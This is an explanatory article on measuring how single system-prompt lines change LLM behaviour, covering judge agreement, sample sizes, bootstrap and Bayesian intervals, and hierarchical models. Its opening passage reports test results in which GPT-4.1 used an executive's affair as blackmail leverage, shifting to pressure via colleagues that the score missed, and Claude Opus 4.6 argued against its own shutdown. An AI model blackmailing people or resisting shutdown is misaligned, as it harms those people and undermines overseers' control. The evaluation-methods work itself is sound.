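According to the main score, removing the three instructions cut blackmail by two-thirds. But GPT-4.1 still used the affair as leverage in 90% of runs. It mostly stopped threatening the executive directly and instead told sympathetic colleagues about the affair so that they could pressure him. The main score didn't count these cases because the model hadn't emailed a threat to the executive. The remaining falls of 6 and about 8 points could be due to chance. A developer who chose prompts by the main score would have favoured changes that made the blackmail harder to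 detect.

The replacement judges weren't always reliable either. In the same scenario, Claude Opus 4.6 never resorted to blackmail but often argued against its shutdown. Removing the instruction about its goals seemed to reduce this resistance from 88% to 55% of runs. The judge behind these figures had a Cohen's κ of only 0.52 when compared with a second judge. Cohen's κ measures agreement beyond chance:

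$$\kappa=\frac{\text{observed agreement}-\text{chance agreement}}{1-\text{chance agreement}}$$

A repeat with 60 runs per arm and a better judge (κ = 0.80) gave 78% with the instruction and 75% without it. The first result may have come from the weaker judge, chance, or both.

A good judge can have a low κ when nearly all replies show the behaviour. One judge of GPT-4.1's emails agreed with its checker on 109 of 120 responses but had a κ of only 0.39. The checker had found leverage in 116 of the 120, so the two would have agreed on 85% by chance. In such cases, reporting the judge's false positives and false negatives separately is more informative than reporting κ.

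### Measuring side effects

The blackmail results also show that a prompt change can change the form of a behaviour while barely changing its rate. A test that counts only refund promises could miss a similar shift in the bicycle shop's assistant. With line 4, the assistant might instead promise store credit, assure customers that the manager will pay, or refuse refunds that the law requires.

Each of these needs its own measure, because the refund score would improve in all three cases. Before the test, the shop should write down the behaviour the line is supposed to change and a few others it must not harm. General measures, such as reply length and whether the assistant solved the customer's problem, are useful for almost any line. Anthropic's limit on reply length passed the company's first evaluations, and the company found the drop in its coding tool's performance only when it ran a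 broader set.

A list like this can cover only the side effects that someone thought of, so the shop should also read some replies from both arms, in random order and without labels. If it notices a new difference, it should define a way to measure that difference and test for it on fresh runs, because any two sets of replies will differ in some way by chance.

### When a run is a long agent session

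An agent that edits code or handles a customer's case may take hundreds of steps, and a line in the system prompt can affect any of them. The experimenter has to decide how to score the whole session. Possible scores include whether the agent ever broke the line's rule, what share of its actions broke it, and whether the task succeeded.

The same line can affect these scores very differently. Suppose an agent breaks a rule in 2% of steps with the line and 4% without it, independently at each step. Over 50 steps, it breaks the rule at least once in 64% of sessions with the line and 87% without it, a difference of 23 percentage points compared with 2 per step. Over 200 steps, the figures are 98% and almost 100%. The line still halves the number of violations, but the score per session barely changes because nearly every session contains at least one.

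A line can also change how long a session lasts. An agent told to check its work may take more steps, which gives it more chances to break another rule. The share of steps with a violation could then fall while the number of violations rises. Sessions that crash or run out of time should stay in the results, because dropping them would hide the harm from a line that makes the agent get stuck.

Every session should begin from the same state, with the same files, accounts and messages. The two arms will then diverge because the user and the tools respond to what the agent does. This divergence is part of the line's effect, so the experimenter shouldn't force later steps to match.

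Replaying only part of a session takes less compute than replaying all of it. For their multi-turn training data, Zeng and colleagues had one model choose a point in a finished conversation and edit the context there. The model under test then continued from that point to the end, and a judge scored its behaviour from 1 to 10. Both versions share the same beginning, so early steps add less noise to the comparison.

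But a replay can't show what the line did before that point, and the earlier steps may preserve its influence after it is removed. If the bicycle assistant has already refused two refunds under line 4, it may refuse a third to stay consistent, even with line 4 gone. A replay works well for testing whether a line matters at one particular decision, but measuring the effect of deleting it from the prompt requires sessions that run without it from the first step.

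## How many runs are needed

If the bicycle shop measures the effect of line 4 twice, it will get two different numbers, even if nothing has changed in between. How many runs it needs depends on the size of these chance differences, which have several causes:

- The model draws tokens at random, so the same message gets different replies.
- A line affects some messages more than others, so a different set of messages would give a different average.
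- The judge makes mistakes. Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing*, used a judge model to score whether other models gave up correct answers when a user objected. It agreed with a human on 81% of 200 conversations.
- The provider's servers can produce different replies even without random sampling.
- The provider may update the model between one batch of runs and the next.

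Running the same messages more times averages out the randomness of sampling, but the test needs more messages to average out the differences between them. Neither corrects for a change in the model partway through the test.

### Variation at temperature 0

Real Python correctly warns that temperature 0 doesn't make results fully reproducible. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), by the AI company Thinking Machines, explains why. Computers round the result of each addition, so the order in which they add numbers can change the sum. For instance, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. A server processes requests from many users together, and the size of this batch can change the order of its additions. The scores of the possible next tokens therefore depend slightly on how busy the server is, and a tiny change can reverse the ranking of two nearly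 tied tokens.

Thinking Machines asked Qwen3-235B to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different replies. All 1,000 replies were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". With software that adds numbers in the same order for every batch size, all 1,000 replies were identical.

Commercial services can also give different answers to the same request. Suzuki (2026), in *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models deterministic*, sent 70 requests to 14 deployments, each a particular model reached through a particular service. The model had to label a medical device requirement as satisfied, not satisfied or impossible to determine. Suzuki repeated each request five times on each of two days, and at least one label changed in 12 of the 14 deployments.

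Only Claude Haiku 4.5 used the temperature 0 setting. Eight deployments rejected it and four ignored it, so most of these results aren't evidence about temperature 0. Through Anthropic's own service, Haiku's label changed within a day on 4 of the 70 requests and its full output changed on 31. Through Amazon Bedrock, the label never changed and the output changed on 2. A label that never changed may still be unstable, because a model that gives a different label in 45% of runs would produce five identical labels about one time in 20.

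### Why one run per arm is not enough

Running each version of the prompt once at temperature 0 and comparing the two replies doesn't measure how often the behaviour occurs, because the model picks the most probable token at each step. If line 4 lowers the probability that the assistant writes "refund" rather than "replacement" from 51% to 49%, the reply switches from "refund" to "replacement", so an effect of 2 percentage points looks like 100. If the line lowers the probability from 45% to 5%, the reply is "replacement" both times, and an effect of 40 points looks like zero.

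Averaging such runs over many messages helps, but it estimates a different rate from the one customers experience at a higher temperature. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the example of yes-or-no questions on which a model's probability of answering correctly ranges evenly from one third to 1, for an average score of 67%. At temperature 0, the model always answers correctly when that probability is above one half and never does when it is below, which raises the average to 75%. Miller therefore advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise. The shop should test its assistant with the settings its customers get.

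### More messages or more runs per message

The shop should send the same messages to both arms, find the difference between the two rates for each message, and average the differences. Statisticians call this pairing. Suppose half the customers insist on a refund and half just ask about one. Without line 4, the assistant promises a refund to 80% of the first group and 20% of the second, and adding the line lowers both rates by 10 percentage points. Pairing ensures that both arms get the same mix of customers. If each arm received its own random messages instead, one might get more of the insistent customers, which could hide or exaggerate the line's effect.

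Miller's analysis gives the variance of the average difference for $N$ messages with $K$ runs each per arm:

$$\operatorname{Var}=\frac{\sigma_{\text{between}}^2+\sigma_{\text{within}}^2/K}{N}$$

Here $\sigma_{\text{between}}$ is the standard deviation of the line's true effect across messages, and $\sigma_{\text{within}}^2$ is the variance between runs of the same message, averaged over the messages and summed over the two arms. The square root of the expression is the standard error, which is roughly the typical size of the chance error in the estimate.

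The table uses $\sigma_{\text{between}}=0.3$, so the line's effect typically differs from its average by about 30 points, and $\sigma_{\text{within}}^2=0.40$.

| Messages | Runs per message in each arm | Total runs per arm | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10 | 500 | 5.1 points |
| 500 | 1 | 500 | 3.1 points |
| 50 | Unlimited | Unlimited | 4.2 points |

With 500 runs per arm, using 500 messages gives a much more precise estimate than using 50. It is even more precise than using 50 messages with unlimited runs. The variance of the estimate is $\sigma_{\text{between}}^2/N+\sigma_{\text{within}}^2/(NK)$, where $N$ is the number of messages and $K$ is the number of runs per message. The second term depends only on the total number of runs, so spreading a fixed number of runs over more messages reduces the first term and leaves the second unchanged.

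The shop may not have 500 messages, especially for a rare subject like injuries. Running each message several times then helps if most of the noise comes from variation between runs. The job site Indeed measured this in 2026 by comparing prompts that asked for a direct answer with prompts that said "Think step by step", using five runs per question. On 1,351 maths questions, the step-by-step instruction raised Gemma 3 12B's accuracy by 42.3 points. The benefit was so consistent between runs that five runs per question made the confidence interval only about 3% narrower than one run. For Qwen 3 8B, the instruction lowered accuracy by 1.0 point, and nearly all the noise came from variation between runs, so five runs cut the interval's width by more than half. Indeed suggests starting with three to five runs per input and using the results to decide whether more are worthwhile.

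In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) compared many pairs of models and found that noise between runs was usually larger than noise between questions. On 164 programming problems, two models' scores had to differ by 11 points to be distinguishable without pairing or repeated runs, but by only 2 to 4 points with both. Two prompts that differ by one line will often behave more alike than two models, so repeated runs could help even more. However, all of Wang's data come from tests of whether answers are correct, and refund promises may vary differently.

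### Testing the full prompt against itself

Before testing any line, the shop should run two batches with the same full prompt and calculate the "effect" as if the prompts were different. The true effect is zero, so the result shows how large a difference chance alone can produce. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) includes a null test of this kind on two samples of the same model.

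With identical prompts, $\sigma_{\text{between}}$ is zero because no message has a true difference. If $\sigma_{\text{within}}^2$ is again 0.40 and each batch has 500 runs, the standard error is 2.8 points, and about 95% of such tests should give a result between −5.5 and +5.5 points, which is the noise floor. A result far outside this range suggests a fault, such as a change of model between the batches or software that returns stored replies.

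A single test gives only one difference, which may be close to zero by chance. The shop should estimate the noise from the variation between runs of each message. In Wang's simulated data for 100 questions and five runs, a noise estimate based only on the five average scores had about 500 times the variance of one that used the results for each question.

A difference above the noise floor may not hold for future customers, because the test repeats the same messages and so doesn't capture the differences between messages. With 50 messages and 10 runs each, the noise floor corresponds to a standard error of 2.8 points, but the standard error for a real line in the earlier example is 5.1 points. For this reason, Wang criticises evaluations that use only the variation between repeated runs.

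### How the number of runs grows

To plan a test, the shop chooses the smallest effect it wants to detect, $\delta$. If $p$ and $q$ are the behaviour rates without and with the line, the number of independent runs per arm is approximately

$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[\,p(1-p)+q(1-q)\,]}{\delta^2}$$

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5% of tests in which the line does nothing. The 0.84 gives the test 80% power, meaning that it detects a real effect of size $\delta$ in 80% of cases. A drop from 50% to 40% requires

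$$n=\frac{7.85\times(0.25+0.24)}{0.10^2}\approx 385$$

The totals below include one arm for the full prompt and one for each line that the shop removes.

| Change in the rate | Runs per arm | Total for 6 lines | Total for 250 lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% to 30% | 91 | 637 | 22,841 |
| 50% to 40% | 385 | 2,695 | 96,635 |
| 50% to 45% | 1,562 | 10,934 | 392,062 |
| 50% to 48% | 9,804 | 68,628 | 2,460,804 |

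Detecting an effect half as large takes roughly four times as many runs. With 100 runs per arm, a test can reliably detect a drop from 50% only if the drop is about 19 points or larger. Behaviours near 0% or 100% need fewer runs for an effect of the same size, because their rates vary less. For line 4, which lowers refund promises from 12% to 2%, about 99 runs per arm are enough, although the formula is less accurate for such low rates.

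Pairing can reduce these numbers. In the example with insistent customers, the average rates are 50% and 40%, but the shop needs only 244 messages, each run once per arm, because the line has the same effect on both groups. The reduction is smaller when a line affects some messages much more than others.

Testing many lines also produces more false alarms. If none of 250 lines had any effect, tests at the 5% level would still show an effect for about 12. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% threshold by the number of lines tested. To detect a drop from 50% to 40% with the same power, the shop then needs about 590 runs per arm when testing six lines and about 1,020 when testing 250. The correction can change conclusions considerably. When *evalci* (2026) reanalysed a public comparison of language models, a third of the gaps between neighbouring ranks were not statistically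 significant after correction.

Every line is compared with the same full-prompt arm, so an unlucky batch there would distort every estimate in the same direction. Giving that arm extra runs reduces this risk and adds little to the total number of runs. Adaptive sampling can save runs by stopping early on lines whose effects are already clear.

### Resampling whole messages

If the shop ran one message 1,000 times, it would know the refund rate for that message precisely but still have little idea how line 4 affects replies to other messages. Repeated runs of a message are independent evidence only about that message. In the example with 50 messages and 10 runs each, treating all 500 runs per arm as independent would give a standard error of 3.1 points instead of 5.1.

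The same applies to messages with a common origin. Miller reports a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. The standard error was three times as large when the calculation treated questions about the same passage as related. If the shop writes five versions of each complaint, it should treat those five as one group.

A bootstrap can handle this by resampling whole messages. With 50 messages, the shop would:

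1. draw 50 messages at random from its test set, allowing repeats
2. keep every run from both arms for each message it draws
3. calculate the average difference between the arms
4. repeat this several thousand times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results

This range is a 95% confidence interval for the line's effect. Each draw repeats some messages and omits others, which imitates the variation the shop would see if it collected new messages.

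Indeed compared this method with four alternatives in simulations of a model that was correct 70% of the time. For each method, it simulated 2,000 experiments and counted how often the 95% interval contained the true 70%. The table shows the results for 200 inputs, with five runs per input except in the first row.

| What the method resamples | Intervals containing the true value | Average width |
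|---|---|---|
| Inputs with only one run each | 96.0% | 12.7 points |
| Whole inputs with all their runs | 95.2% | 5.9 points |
| Inputs, then one run from each | 100.0% | 12.7 points |
| Inputs, then runs within each input | 98.9% | 7.8 points |
| The most common answer for each input | 0.0% | 8.9 points |

Resampling whole inputs gave the narrowest intervals, and they still contained the true value about 95% of the time. Resampling the runs as well counts the noise between runs twice, because each input's average already contains that noise.

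Using the most common answer failed completely because it doesn't measure how often a single answer is correct. If there are only two options and each answer is correct 70% of the time, the majority of three answers is correct 78% of the time. The same mistake could make line 4 look almost useless. If 12% of replies contain a promise without the line and 2% do with it, a majority of five replies would contain one only 1.4% of the time without the line and almost never with it. The shop's customers get one reply each, so the relevant effect is the 10-point difference between single replies.

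In these simulations, runs of the same input varied almost as much as runs of different inputs, which exaggerates the differences between the methods, but Indeed expects their ranking to hold more generally. Citing earlier statistical research, Indeed also notes that resampling whole inputs can give intervals that are too narrow when there are very few inputs. The method therefore won't make a test based on a handful of messages reliable.

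### Keeping the arms comparable

The shop should run both arms at about the same time. For each message, it can send the full prompt and the shortened prompt close together, in random order. In Suzuki's results, Gemini 3.8 Flash gave the same label in all five runs within each day, but on one or two requests the label changed between days, even though the model's identifier stayed the same. If the shop tested the full prompt on Monday and the shortened one on Tuesday, it could mistake such a change for an effect of the line.

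The shop should also use a dated model version where the provider offers one. *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (2026) warns that a general name such as "gpt-4o" can refer to different versions over time. Replies often include the exact version used, and the shop should save it with each run. *Specification Before Generation* (2026) recorded the version for every output, and had to change its plans on the day of the experiment because a new OpenAI model had replaced the one it intended to test. Both arms should also go through the same service. In *Towards Reproducible LLM Evaluation*, Blackwell, Barry and Cohn (2024) found a small but statistically significant difference between GPT-3.5 Turbo's scores through Microsoft's service (83.3%) and OpenAI's (84.0%).

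Finally, the shop should keep every reply, along with its prompt, settings, time and score. If it later finds a fault in the judge, it can rescore the old replies without paying for new runs. *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (2026) has such a record of roughly 180,000 requests, so other researchers can recalculate its results even after the providers change or withdraw the models.

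## Putting a credible interval on each line's effect

The bootstrap gives a confidence interval for a line's effect, but it works poorly with few messages. If none of five replies promises a refund, every resample also contains no promises, so the bootstrap puts the rate at exactly 0% with no uncertainty. A credible interval avoids this problem and gives the probability that the effect lies in a certain range, which is usually what people want to know. But it requires a prior, a statement of how plausible each rate was before the test.

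### From a count to a range of rates

Let $p$ be the unknown rate at which the assistant promises a refund. If the shop runs $n$ different messages once each and $k$ replies contain a promise, the probability of that result is proportional to $p^k(1-p)^{n-k}$. This expression is called the likelihood. Multiplying it by the prior gives the posterior, which describes how plausible each rate is after the test:

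$$\text{posterior}(p)\propto\text{prior}(p)\times p^k(1-p)^{n-k}$$

A uniform prior treats every rate from 0 to 100% as equally plausible. The posterior is then a beta distribution, $\text{Beta}(k+1,\,n-k+1)$, with a mean of $(k+1)/(n+2)$. The prior therefore has the same effect as adding two imaginary replies, one with a promise and one without.

Suppose the shop tests line 4 on messages from customers who insist on a refund, so promises are more common than in the earlier examples. It tests 50 messages with the full prompt and 50 others with line 4 removed. The assistant promises a refund in 3 replies with the line and 17 without it. The posterior with the line is Beta(4, 48), which has an average of 7.7% and puts 95% of the probability between 2% and 16%. The posterior without the line is Beta(18, 34), with an average of 34.6% and a 95% range from 22% to 48%.

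The same formula works when the count is zero. After 0 promises in 5 replies, the posterior is Beta(1, 6), and the 95% range runs from 0.4% to 46%. Five replies without a promise are therefore weak evidence that promises are rare.

### Subtracting one rate from the other

The shop wants an interval for the difference between the two rates. It can get one by simulation, using the method that Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, recommend for comparing two models:

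1. Draw a random rate from the posterior with the line, for example 7%.
2. Draw a random rate from the posterior without the line, for example 31%.
3. Subtract one from the other, which here gives a reduction of 24 points.
4. Repeat this 100,000 times and sort the results.
5. Take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles as the ends of the 95% credible interval.

These draws require no further calls to the model, so the calculation takes less than a second. The table compares the test of line 4 with a much smaller test.

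| Promises with the line | Promises without it | Difference in the sample | Average reduction in the posterior | 95% credible interval | Probability that the line lowers the rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 50 | 17 of 50 | 28 points | 27 points | 12 to 42 points | Over 99.9% |
| 0 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 40 points | 29 points | −15 to 69 points | 91% |

After the test with 50 messages per arm, there is about a 99% probability that line 4 reduces refund promises by at least 10 points. The smaller test gives a similar estimate, but its result is also compatible with the line *increasing* promises by 15 points.

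In the smaller test, the estimate is well below the 40 points in the sample because each arm has two imaginary replies and only five real ones. With 50 real replies per arm, the imaginary ones change the estimate by only about 1 point.

This method assumes that the two arms are independent. If the shop sends the same messages to both arms, as advised earlier, their results will usually be correlated, and treating them as independent makes the interval wider than necessary. Bowyer and colleagues also provide a paired method. It draws 10,000 combinations of two rates and a correlation from the prior and weights each combination by how probable it makes the paired results. It then resamples the combinations by weight and takes the interval from the percentiles of the difference between the two rates. Bowyer and colleagues consider the independent method a reasonable alternative that is easier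 to program.

Neither version corrects for a judge model whose errors differ between the arms.

### How credible and confidence intervals differ

A 95% credible interval contains the true effect with 95% probability, given the data, the model and the prior. A 95% confidence interval comes from a procedure that would capture the true effect in 95% of repeated experiments. People often misread that 95% as the probability that one particular interval contains the true effect.

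The usual confidence interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. It relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), under which the average of many independent results follows a bell curve. For line 4, this method gives a reduction of 13 to 43 points, almost the same as the credible interval of 12 to 42. The two intervals tend to agree when there are many runs, the rates aren't close to 0% or 100%, and the prior is weak.

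With five runs per arm, the two intervals differ. The CLT interval is −3 to 83 points, and the credible interval is −15 to 69. If none of the five replies in either arm contained a promise, the CLT interval would run from 0 to 0, which would make it look, wrongly, as if the line certainly has no effect. The credible interval would run from about −36 to +36 points. Bowyer and colleagues found the same fault in real data. On a test of tool use with only 20 questions, some CLT intervals for a model's accuracy had no width and others extended below 0% or above 100%.

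They also measured coverage, which is how often each type of interval contains the true value. They drew 100 true rates between 0 and 1 and simulated 200 tests for each rate at each of four sizes ($N=3$, 10, 30 and 100 questions), for a total of 80,000 simulated tests per experiment. The table summarises which intervals were reliable when $N$ was small.

| What the interval estimates | Reliable with few questions | Too narrow with few questions |
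|---|---|---|
| One rate | Bayesian, Wilson | CLT, bootstrap |
| Difference between two separate samples | Bayesian | CLT |
| Difference on the same questions | Paired Bayesian | CLT, bootstrap |
| One rate, with questions in related groups | Bayesian with a term for groups | CLT, even when adjusted for groups |

The Wilson interval, a confidence interval for yes-or-no results, avoids the problem for a single rate without Bayesian statistics. Another such interval, the Clopper–Pearson, contained the true value often enough but was wider than necessary.

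Even at $N=100$, the 95% CLT interval for one rate contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. It does much worse in smaller tests because the answers are more likely to all agree, and the interval then has no width and misses the true rate. If all rates are equally likely, so is every count from 0 to $N$, and all the answers agree with probability $2/(N+1)$. This is 50% for $N=3$, 18% for $N=10$, 6% for $N=30$ and 2% for $N=100$, so with three questions the interval contains the true rate at most half the time.

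The Bayesian interval did well partly because the simulated rates came from a uniform distribution, which was also the prior. Under those conditions, a 95% credible interval must have 95% coverage on average. For a fairer test, Bowyer and colleagues repeated the simulations with true rates that didn't match the prior, using rates clustered around 17%, 50% or 83%, and fixed rates. For a single rate, the mismatch made the Bayesian intervals too wide, but this problem faded quickly as $N$ grew. Across their experiments, Bayesian coverage was generally no lower than that of the CLT intervals and was often better, especially in small tests. This supports using credible intervals for small tests of prompt lines, though the advantage disappears with thousands of runs.

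### Showing that a line has no practical effect

An interval that includes zero doesn't show that a line does nothing. The interval from the five-message test of line 4 includes zero, but it also includes a reduction of 69 points. To conclude that a line has no practical effect, the shop needs an interval that excludes every effect large enough to matter.

The shop therefore has to decide beforehand on the smallest effect that matters. Suppose it wouldn't care about a change of less than 5 points in the rate of friendly replies. It tests line 6 ("Be friendly") with 1,000 messages per arm and finds 905 friendly replies with the line and 900 without it. The posteriors are Beta(906, 96) and Beta(901, 101), and the 95% credible interval for the effect is −2 to +3 points. This interval lies entirely between −5 and +5, so the shop can conclude that the line has no practical effect on friendliness.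 The probability that the effect is smaller than 5 points in either direction is over 99.9%.

Other results for line 6 would lead to other conclusions:

| Friendly replies with the line | Friendly replies without it | 95% credible interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 905 of 1,000 | 900 of 1,000 | −2 to +3 points | No practical effect |
| 91 of 100 | 90 of 100 | −7 to +9 points | Undecided |
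| 9,050 of 10,000 | 8,900 of 10,000 | +0.7 to +2.3 points | A real effect, but too small to matter |
| 460 of 500 | 425 of 500 | +3 to +11 points | A real effect that may or may not matter |

In the second row, the two rates differ by only 1 point, but there is about a 25% probability that the true effect is at least 5 points in either direction. In the third row, a test only of whether the effect is zero would give a significant result, which might lead the shop to keep a line it has no reason to keep.

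Showing that an effect is small takes many runs. If both rates are about 90% and the samples happen to match exactly, the shop needs at least about 280 runs per arm for the interval to fit between −5 and +5 points. The samples will usually differ a little by chance, so it needs about 760 runs per arm for an 80% chance that the interval fits in that range when the line has no effect. If both rates are near 50%, it needs about 2,100 runs per arm.

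Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) suggest a different rule in *HiBayES*, a statistical framework for AI evaluations. They compare the separate 95% intervals of two models. If the intervals don't overlap, the models perform differently. If the narrower interval lies entirely inside the wider one, the models are equivalent. If the intervals overlap only partially, the result is inconclusive.

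The equivalence rule is unsafe for prompt lines because a very uncertain result can satisfy it. Suppose 5 of 10 replies are friendly with a line and 50 of 100 are friendly without it. The first rate's interval is 23% to 77%, which contains the second rate's interval of 40% to 60%. The two prompts would count as equivalent under the rule, even though the data are compatible with an effect of more than 25 points in either direction.

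The rule can also miss a real difference. Suppose 10 of 50 replies in one arm contain a promise, and 20 of 50 in the other. The separate intervals, 11% to 33% and 28% to 54%, overlap, so the rule gives no conclusion. But the interval for the difference is about 2 to 36 points, which excludes zero. Comparing the interval for the difference with the smallest effect that matters avoids both errors.

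### How much the prior matters

Critics of Bayesian methods object that the choice of prior is subjective. A manager who is convinced that line 4 works could choose a prior that favours that conclusion, and the result of a small test would then mostly reflect the manager's opinion. Bowyer and colleagues respond by using uniform priors, so that the results depend almost entirely on the data. Luettgau and colleagues argue that a uniform prior is often unreasonable, since experimenters usually know that some results are more likely than others. They prefer mildly informative priors and point out that the analyst has to state a prior openly, so others can criticise it.

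Changing the prior is the simplest way to see whether it matters. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (Kher, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses a Beta(0.5, 0.5) prior in its test of harmful requests. This prior favours rates near 0% and 100%, and was chosen because a model tends to refuse a request either nearly always or hardly ever. With this prior, the estimated reduction from line 4 changes from 26.9 to 27.5 points in the test with 50 messages per arm, and from 29 to 33 points in the test with five. If a different reasonable prior would change the shop's decision, the shop needs more runs.

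Uniform priors also carry a strong, easily overlooked assumption about effect sizes. If the rates with and without a line are each equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%, independently of each other, there is a 25% probability that they differ by more than 50 points and only about a 10% probability that they differ by less than 5. That is a poor fit for a long system prompt, where many lines probably do very little. The assumption hardly matters with 1,000 runs per arm, but in small tests it makes large effects look too plausible. A team that tests many lines can do better by using its results to estimate how large the effects usually are.

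### Testing many lines together

A hierarchical model estimates the effects of all the lines at once. It usually works with log-odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, so that no estimated rate can fall below 0% or rise above 100%. Let $p_{il}$ be the rate of the behaviour on message $i$ when line $l$ is missing. A simple model is

$$\log\frac{p_{il}}{1-p_{il}}=\alpha+u_i-\beta_l$$

$$u_i\sim\text{Normal}(0,\sigma^2),\qquad\beta_l\sim\text{Normal}(\mu,\tau^2)$$

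Here $\alpha$ is the typical log-odds under the full prompt, $u_i$ describes how prone message $i$ is to the behaviour, and $\beta_l$ is the effect of line $l$. The full prompt has no $\beta_l$ term. The second row contains the shared priors. The model assumes the line effects come from one bell curve and estimates the curve's centre $\mu$ and spread $\tau$ from all the lines together.

In the earlier example, line 4 lowered the rate of refund promises from 12% to 2%, an effect of −1.9 in log-odds. The same effect would lower a rate of 50% to 13%, a drop of 37 points instead of 10. A single log-odds effect can therefore describe a line that changes little on easy messages and a lot on borderline ones. To report the result in percentage points, the shop uses each posterior draw to calculate every message's rate with and without the line, then averages the differences across messages.

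If a line affects some messages much more than others, even in log-odds, the statistical model needs an additional term for each combination of line and message. Without these terms, the interval will be too narrow, for the same reason that it is too narrow when you treat repeated runs of one message as independent.

#### Shrinking chance extremes

The shared prior pulls each line's estimate towards the average, a process known as shrinkage. A version in percentage points shows how it works. Suppose the average effect is zero, the true effects have a standard deviation of $\tau$, and a line's raw estimate has a standard error of $s$. The new estimate is

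$$\text{shrunken estimate}=\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+s^2}\times\text{raw estimate}$$

Suppose the shop tests 250 lines with about 300 runs per arm, so that the standard error $s$ is 4 points, and the estimated typical size of a line's effect is about 2 points ($\tau=2$). One line has a raw effect of 12 points. If all 250 lines did nothing, there would still be a roughly even chance of at least one result this extreme, so luck probably explains much of it. The formula multiplies the estimate by 4/20, which reduces it to 2.4 points. With a standard error of 1 point, the multiplier would be 4/5 and the estimate would be 9.6 points.

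The table compares this with the Bonferroni correction.

| Method | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| The line on its own | 12 points | 4 to 20 points |
| Bonferroni correction for 250 lines | 12 points | −3 to 27 points |
| Shared prior | 2.4 points | −1 to 6 points |

With either method, the shop can no longer claim that the line clearly works. Bonferroni keeps the exaggerated estimate and widens the interval around it, while the shared prior lowers the estimate and narrows the interval. The shared prior is more useful for deciding which lines to keep, because the shop needs to know how large each effect probably is. Bonferroni limits the chance of even one false alarm among all 250 lines to 5%, which the shared prior doesn't guarantee.

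Luettgau and colleagues state that hierarchical models need no correction for multiple comparisons because one model estimates all the parameters together. The UK AI Security Institute's summary of the work, *HiBayES*, repeats the claim. It is right only to the extent that the shared prior provides the correction. If the shop used a single model but gave each of 250 useless lines a separate uniform prior, about 12 of them would still have intervals that excluded zero.

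Shrinkage can also hide a line that really does have an unusually large effect. Suppose almost every line in a prompt does nothing, so $\tau$ is 2 points, but line 4 has a raw effect of −27 points with a standard error of 7.5. The formula would shrink its effect to about −2 points. Running more messages for line 4 would solve this. The shop could also use a prior with heavier tails than the bell curve, which allows a few lines to have much larger effects than the rest. Or it could give prohibitions and lines about tone separate priors.

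#### What HiBayES found on real evaluations

Luettgau and colleagues analysed Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers to 1,257 coding questions and 6,768 reasoning questions. Their hierarchical model estimated its accuracy at 47% for coding (interval 44% to 49%) and 84% for reasoning (83% to 85%). Pooling all the answers would give an overall accuracy of about 78%, because there were far more reasoning questions. The hierarchical model's overall estimate was midway between the accuracies for the two subjects. When estimating a prompt line's overall effect, the shop can weight the kinds of message equally or by their share of real traffic, depending on what it wants to know.

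Luettgau and colleagues also tested whether more reasoning helped several models on GAIA, a set of tasks for AI assistants that can require several steps and web searches. They used 165 tasks, with about 10 attempts per task and setting. Most tasks were solved either on every attempt or on none. A statistical model that gave each task its own success rate explained these results much better than a simpler one. More reasoning helped o3-mini at every level of difficulty, but helped o1 only on easy and medium tasks. A developer could use the same approach to test whether a line in an agent's prompt helps on some kinds of task and not others.

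The paper's priors would need to change for prompt lines. The first two examples use a prior under which subjects differ by only about 0.1 in log-odds, or 2.5 percentage points for a rate near 50%. With thousands of answers, the data could overcome this assumption. But in the test with 50 messages per arm, the raw effect of line 4 is about −2.1 in log-odds, so the same prior could shrink it severely.

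#### Checking the model

The shop can detect such a problem before collecting any data by running a prior predictive check, which involves generating imaginary results from the priors and looking at whether they are believable. If the imaginary lines almost never change a rate by more than 5 points, the prior is too narrow for a prompt that may contain rules as powerful as line 4.

Hierarchical models usually have no simple formula for the posterior, so the software explores it with long random walks through the possible values. HiBayES runs four separate walks, discards the first 2,000 steps of each and keeps the next 2,000 to 4,000. The analyst then checks that the walks agree, that they contain enough independent information, and that there were few or no numerical failures. These checks test only the computation, so a model that fits the assistant's behaviour poorly can still pass them.

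The analyst can check the statistical model by generating new results from it and comparing them with the real ones. If 30 of 50 messages got the same result in all ten real runs but only 10 did in the generated data, the model has missed an important difference between messages. Luettgau and colleagues compare their models with an information criterion, a score that estimates how well each would predict new data. This score can identify the best of several models, but even the best may be poor.

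These checks take skill, and Luettgau and colleagues rate quality control for their method as difficult. For the six lines of the bicycle prompt, separate intervals with a Bonferroni correction are probably good enough. The hierarchical model becomes worthwhile with dozens or hundreds of lines, which provide enough information to estimate how much effects vary from line to line.

### Choosing where to run the next test

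Posteriors can also show where another run would be most informative. Kher and colleagues apply this to a fixed set of inputs, where the aim is to count how many have a success rate above some threshold $\nu$. Let $\gamma_m$ be the current probability that input $m$ is at or below the threshold. The uncertainty about that input is $\gamma_m(1-\gamma_m)$, which is largest when $\gamma_m$ is one half. If the next run succeeds, $\gamma_m$ changes to $\gamma_{m,1}$, and if it fails, to $\gamma_{m,0}$. With $\theta_m$ as the input's estimated success rate, the expected reduction in uncertainty from one more run is

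$$\gamma_m(1-\gamma_m)-\bigl[\theta_m\gamma_{m,1}(1-\gamma_{m,1})+(1-\theta_m)\gamma_{m,0}(1-\gamma_{m,0})\bigr]$$

The method runs the input with the largest expected reduction, updates its posterior and repeats the calculation. The table shows three messages with a threshold of 50% and uniform priors.

| Runs so far | Probability that the rate is at most 50% | Expected reduction from one more run |
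|---|---|---|
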